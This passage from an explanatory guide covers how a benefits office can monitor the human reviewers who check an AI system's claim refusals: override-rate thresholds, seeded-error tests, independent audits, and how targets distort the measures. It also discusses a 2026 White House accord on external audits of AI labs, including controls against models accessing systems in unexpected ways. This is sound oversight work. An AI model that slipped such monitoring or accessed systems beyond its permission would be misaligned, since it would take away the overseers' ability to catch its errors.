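| 14 or fewer overrides in a day | The team leader, the next morning | The team leader checks staffing, case mix and software changes, and auditors recheck some of that day's agreements |
| 46 or more overrides in a day | The team leader, the same day if possible | The team leader looks for a shared cause and restricts the affected use if there is one |
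| Reviewers catch 44 or fewer of 81 seeded errors | The director | The director orders retraining or a lighter caseload, then a new test within a month |
| Reviewers miss most seeded errors of one type | The director and the data team | The data team adds a trigger or an automatic check for that type |
| Reviewers catch less than 47% of seeded wrong refusals in a repeat test | The director, who informs the board | The director suspends recommendations to refuse, and caseworkers decide those claims |

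The limit of 44 comes from the same three-standard-deviation rule. By the formula used earlier to choose cases, a ten-minute review of a refusal costs the office more than it saves when the rate is below 47%. The office could justify sending out the system's refusals because people were checking them. If the checks don't work, the office loses that justification, even if the system is no worse than before.

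Retraining reviewers is often the wrong response to a bad test result. Training may help if one reviewer misses errors that the others catch, but if all the reviewers miss the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or the task itself. For example, if reviewers don't notice that the system has read two months' pay as one month's, software could flag any income that is double the previous month's.

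### What auditors should examine

The team leaders and the data team work for the service they measure, so someone else has to check their results. Internal auditors should draw their own sample from the system log, including claims on which the reviewer agreed with the system and claims that no reviewer saw. They should also write the seeded errors, because the head of the claims service would have a reason to prefer easy ones. They can pick a few days when overrides fell outside the limits and check what the team leader did. Once a year, they should run a drill in which a reviewer orders a suspension, and time how long the system takes to stop.

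The EDPS checklist also recommends that organisations define indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and report them to management. It suggests measuring how quickly operators react, how often they disagree with each other and how oversight affects the quality of decisions. It also recommends periodically testing operators without the system's support, which would show whether caseworkers could still decide claims during a suspension.

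The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for periodic internal audits of decision logs and an independent third-party audit that covers the operators' roles as well as the system. It sets no pass marks, so an office could complete every item with a detection rate of 20%.

Outside audits have also become part of US policy on AI developers. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according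 to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Little is public about what these auditors will examine. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the auditor and an internal team will "monitor model safety". The internal controls should ensure that models don't access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. None of these commitments mentions testing the people who monitor the models.

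Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A firm that helped design a company's controls has a reason to approve them, and a favourable report on a narrow question can be mistaken for approval of the whole system.

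A benefits office that buys a model from one of these companies should check what the audit covered before relying on it. Even a thorough audit of the model would not show whether the office's own reviewers notice a wrongly refused claim. When the office hires its own outside auditor, the contract should let the auditor choose the cases, watch reviewers at work and report bad results directly to the board. The published report should list what the auditor did not examine.

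### How targets spoil the measures

A measure becomes less informative once people's pay or jobs depend on it, because they have a reason to improve the number any way they can. If the office set a 10% override target, a reviewer below it on Friday afternoon could reach it by overturning a few borderline claims.

Reviewers could earn a bonus for catching seeded errors by lowering their threshold for overriding the AI. In the earlier calculation, a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 70% to 84%, but it also raises the number of wrong decisions from 30 a day to 41. The office should never report the detection rate without the false-override rate, because the detection rate alone would make this change look like a success.

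Airports have faced a similar problem. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Average scores at the airport they studied rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just become familiar with the images. The scores also became less useful for telling screeners apart as they approached the maximum. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and consider covert tests necessary as well.

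The benefits office should likewise retire seeded claims after a few uses and keep some tests that only the auditors know about. It should use team results mainly to change workloads, screens and triggers. Individual scores can help reviewers decide what to practise, once there are enough scores to be reliable, but they should not affect pay. Speed targets can also undermine review, as they did in the Robodebt scheme, so auditors should check managers' targets as well as reviewers' records.
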